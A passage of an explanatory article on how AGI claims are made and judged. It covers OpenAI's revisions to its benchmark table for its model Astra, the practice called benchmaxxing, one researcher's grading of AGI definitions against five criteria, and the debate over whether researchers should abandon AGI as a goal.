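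Companies also rate their own products on scales they publish, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaGo and AlphaFold and OpenAI did when it put itself at level 1 in 2024. A company that writes the definition, chooses the tests, runs them and announces the result can favour itself at each step. That doesn't make the ratings wrong. OpenAI's rating was modest, and nobody else could have tested its unreleased models.

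Emily Forlini of Fortune compared archived copies of the launch post and found that OpenAI had changed five figures in its results table after publication, according to The Next Web. Astra's listed hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Some edits favoured competitors, including increases to two Anthropic scores on a medical test. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs.

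The draft that journalists received before the launch gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, and the published post gave 99.99%. OpenAI may have switched to a result from a different effort setting, since ARC Prize's table lists Astra at 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. If OpenAI switched to the best of its six results, it gained a little over a point, far less than the 37-point difference between harnesses. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI considers late changes normal and would only require companies to say what they changed, a rule that would be easy to adopt and would have made Forlini's investigation unnecessary.

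Independent critics have interests too. Marcus has a reputation as a sceptic to protect and has offered bets on his view. ARC Prize benefits from continued attention to its tests, but it published all twelve scores and costs, including those favourable to Astra, so readers who distrust its conclusion can judge the results themselves.

### Grading the definitions themselves

If people can choose a definition after seeing the results, it helps to know which definitions could settle a dispute. To investigate this, Aguilera Briones sorted definitions in June 2026 into five families by what they measure: performance on tasks, economic substitution, levels of capability such as DeepMind's, psychological tests, and efficiency at learning new skills. People who hold a sixth position refuse to give a yes-or-no answer. Aguilera Briones also rated definitions as low, partial or high on five criteria.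 Here are the ratings for a typical "better than people at many tasks" definition and for the one in OpenAI's charter.

| Criterion | Better than people at many tasks | OpenAI's charter |
|---|---|---|
| Could competent graders agree on the result? | Partial | Partial |
| Does it require a breadth of tasks fixed in advance? | Low | Partial |
| Does it state whether the system must act autonomously? | Low | Partial |
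| Does it specify the human comparison? | Low | Partial |
| Does the same rule give comparable results over time? | Unstable | Partial |

The first definition does badly mainly because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks and the humans. The charter does better because it specifies paid work and the people who do it, but it leaves open which occupations count and how good the work must be.

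Aguilera Briones then tested a sample claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under the performance family of definitions, but not under the families based on capability levels, psychological tests and skill learning. Judging it under the economic family would require evidence that AI was replacing workers. The claim uses the well-educated adult from the psychological definition, but replaces the requirement to match that adult across all ten abilities with outperforming the adult on "many" tasks.

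The study is limited because one person chose the definitions, devised the criteria and did all the scoring, and nobody has yet checked whether a second grader would agree. The criteria also favour definitions that can produce a public verdict, but a forecaster might reasonably prefer one that is easy to plot on a graph.

The study's evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, before Astra. The skill-learning verdict would need the most urgent update, because it relied on a 2025 competition in which the best entry solved only 24% of the puzzles in an earlier ARC test. Astra's scores have made that evidence out of date, although ARC Prize still declines to call the model AGI. The study's prediction that better systems wouldn't end the argument has held up well so far. On 3 September, Brockman, Marcus and ARC Prize drew three different conclusions from the same ARC-AGI-3 results.

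Besides its five ratings, Aguilera Briones's framework includes an audit of who wrote a definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check it and who may change it. The audit applies equally to governments and companies, since a ministry that rewrites the definition to suit a national champion has the same conflict of interest as a laboratory that writes its own. Huang's announcement is nearly impossible to audit because it contained no criterion to check or change.

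In February 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who announce AGI have weakened a term that originally meant flexible competence in new situations. They count economic definitions among the distortions. The history doesn't fully support them, because when Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, he meant machines that could take over industrial and military work. They are right that good results on familiar tests don't prove flexibility, whatever the term originally meant.

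### Should researchers give up AGI as a goal?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues went further in 2025 and argued that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal. They described six traps that come with it. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word without noticing that they want different things. Another is bad science, because a vague goal makes it hard to design an experiment that could show failure. Researchers may also present a choice about values as purely technical, or pursue a goal because of funding and fashion rather than its merit. They may put off deciding what a system is for by promising that it will do everything. And they may exclude the communities and disciplines that would have chosen other goals.

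They recommend pursuing several goals at once, making each goal more specific, and having a wider group of people choose them. For example, a team that aimed to halve the time it takes to diagnose a rare disease would know whether it had succeeded.

September's events are good evidence for the first trap. Huang, Marcus and Agüera y Arcas all used the term "AGI", but Huang said it arrived with Astra, Marcus placed it in the future, and Agüera y Arcas placed it several years ago. The events are weaker evidence for the second trap, because people with a vague aim can still build precise tests. ARC-AGI-3 came from an organisation that treats AGI as its goal, and it is a fairly careful test that earlier models failed badly.

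Supporters of a common goal can reply that somebody needs to track the whole range of what a system can do. If every team measures only its own application, nobody may notice that one model has become good at hundreds of jobs that no team chose as targets. Breadth matters for safety as well as for profit, since Astra is both a useful office assistant and the first model that OpenAI has rated "critical" for its hacking ability.

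Graded scales can be useful without serving as a goal. A hospital, a regulator and a safety team can all use the finding that a model outperforms 90% of a specified group at a specified task in a specified harness, whether or not they believe in AGI. DeepMind's researchers have used their levels to decide which dangers to prepare for first. Researchers could follow the advice of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues about what to aim for and still publish percentiles.

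The names of the levels are harder to defend. With names like "Emerging AGI" and "Competent AGI", people may skip the profile and argue about the term "AGI", and a company can quote the name in an advertisement without mentioning the human sample or the harness. Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by giving ten percentiles and no overall label, though such a profile is hard to fit into a headline and impossible to fit into a three-word claim like Huang's.
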